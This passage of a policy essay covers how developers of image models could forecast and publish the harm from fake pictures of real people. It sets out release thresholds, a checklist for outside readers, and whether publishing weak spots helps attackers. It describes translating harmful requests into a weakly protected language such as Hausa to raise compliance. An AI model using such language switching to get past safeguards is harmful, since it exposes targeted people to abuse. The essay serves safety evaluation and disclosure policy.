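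Bans on nudification tools, such as the one in the EU's 2026 regulation, prohibit a type of product but don't require the developer of a general-purpose model to estimate who would suffer if people misused it.

### How a forecast should change a release decision

For some dangers, developers have already decided which results would change a release. To test its image model for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, OpenAI had it write out its reasoning and answers inside a picture. The model stayed below the thresholds, but OpenAI applied the safeguards for a high-risk biology model as a precaution. The model's card describes no comparable threshold for fake pictures of real people. CDT and Data & Society asked NIST to press developers to be more open about how they decide what level of risk is tolerable, which would be useful for fake pictures too.

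A developer could set a ceiling on any group's burden, limit the gap between groups, or prioritize the group that would be worst off. These rules can lead to different choices. In this invented example, a developer can release a model with any one of three safeguard setups. Group A has 900,000 people and group B has 100,000, and burdens are per 100,000 people.

| Version | Burden of A | Burden of B | Gap | Total harm |
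|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 48 | 43 | 93 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 405 |
| 3 | 15 | 35 | 20 | 170 |

With a ceiling of 50, all three versions pass, and a developer who then minimises total harm will choose version 1. If the gap may not exceed 10, only version 2 passes. A developer who gives priority to the worst-off group will choose version 3, because B's burden is lowest under that version.

Version 2 is worse than version 3 for both groups, so a limit on the gap is a bad condition for release. It works better as a trigger for investigation, since a wide gap may come from a safeguard the developer can fix. Choosing between versions 1 and 3 is harder. Compared with version 1, version 3 causes 13 fewer units of harm to group B and 90 more to group A. Someone who cares mainly about the total will prefer version 1, and someone who thinks group B already bears too much may accept the extra harm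 to group A. Better data won't resolve that disagreement, so the developer should say which view it took.

A ceiling also has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose the 90% range for each burden runs from a third of the best guess to three times it. In version 1, the best guess for B is just under the ceiling, but the true burden has a 48% chance of being above it. Even in version 3 the chance is about 30%. If the rule allowed no group more than a 10% chance of exceeding the ceiling of 50, the best guess would have to be about 21 or lower, and all three versions would fail. The developer would then have to strengthen the safeguards or get better evidence. This gives it a reason to pay for a victim survey, whereas a rule based only on best guesses has no penalty for uncertainty.

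I would use the ceiling, stated as a probability, to decide which versions may be released, then choose among those that pass by giving priority to the worst-off group. The developer also has to compare each version with not releasing the model, counting the benefits to ordinary users as well as the harm that would happen anyway. It should publish whatever rule it picks, including the numbers, before the test results come in, so that it can't set the ceiling just above whatever it finds.

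### A checklist for an outside reader

Each question in the table is meant to expose a particular fault.

| Question | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Do the results by age or sex describe targets or users? | The developer tested what teenagers may ask for, but not what adults may do to a teenager's photograph. |
| Where did the developer count fake images of real people? | A broad category dilutes a high failure rate. |
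| How many prompts and failures are behind each rate? | A rate of zero comes from a few dozen prompts. |
| Where did the number of attempts against each group come from? | The developer treats equal compliance as equal harm. |
| How often did the model refuse harmless requests about each group? | The model looks protective because it won't discuss the group. |
| Did native speakers check the scoring in each language? | The automatic judge misses harm in some languages. |
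| Which version of the model did testers use, and with which safeguards? | The results describe a product that users never get. |
| Are burdens given before and after subtracting other tools? | The developer hides behind the worst nudify app. |
| When did the developer fix the groups, weights and release rule? | It chose whichever measure looked best. |
| Are unknown values marked as unknown? | Readers take a blank to mean that a group is safe. |
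| Does last year's forecast appear beside what happened? | The developer keeps using a method that doesn't work. |

Readers need to know which version of a system was tested to interpret its failure rates. OpenAI ran its main harmful-request tests on GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards that users encounter, but tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with all safeguards on. Both choices are defensible, but comparing the two sets of failure rates would not show which product is safer.

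A developer could answer every question and still have poor data. The last question deserves the most weight because a comparison of an old forecast with events is difficult to fake if the original is public and dated. Corrections should be dated too. OpenAI does this in the change log of its GPT-6 Astra card, where it reports, for example, that it revised some health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

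### Does publishing weak spots help attackers?

If a developer announces that its model complies with 15% of harmful requests in Hausa and 5% in English, some people will start translating their requests into Hausa. This is a serious objection to publishing results by language, because an attacker can change the language of a request in seconds.

The concern that published results could help attackers is much weaker for results by target group. Suppose the card showed that the model protects women less well than men. Daniel would gain nothing from knowing this, because he is targeting Maya in particular. The same is true of a man threatening his former wife. Fraudsters are the exception, since many of them don't care whom they rob and could switch to a group the model protects badly. Even they would probably learn more by trying the model for a few hours.

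Developers can withhold the dangerous details without hiding everything. They could group results, for instance by publishing one average for several languages, but grouping is a poor choice when readers need to know how the results differ. If compliance is 15% in one of five languages and 5% in the others, the average is 7%, and the people most at risk can't tell that the weak language is theirs.

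Delaying publication works better. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a fault before they publish it. With a new model every ten or eleven weeks, a table published after 90 days would often describe a model that already has a successor. The developer should test the successor for the same weakness before the table is published, but the deadline should hold even if the weakness remains. Otherwise, the developer could postpone publication forever by never fixing it.

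The third option is to show the full results to auditors. OpenAI already does something similar for other dangers. It published only a summary of its safeguards report for two smaller GPT-6 models, withholding details that might help attackers. Its internal Safety Advisory Group used the full version, but an independent group would reassure outsiders more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let four private red-teaming firms see which stage of its safeguards had blocked each request, so it is feasible to share sensitive information with outsiders.

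The Digital Services Act is a good model because it lets a platform cut material from its public risk report if publishing it would create serious security weaknesses or harm users, but requires the platform to send regulators the complete report and explain the cuts. For a misuse forecast, this would mean publishing the burdens and compliance rates for each target group at release, except that fraud results would go to auditors first where a gap is large. Publication of results for a badly protected language could wait for a repair or the 90-day deadline. The exact wordings that got past the safeguards should go only to auditors, because readers don't need them to judge the forecast and attackers could copy them into the model.
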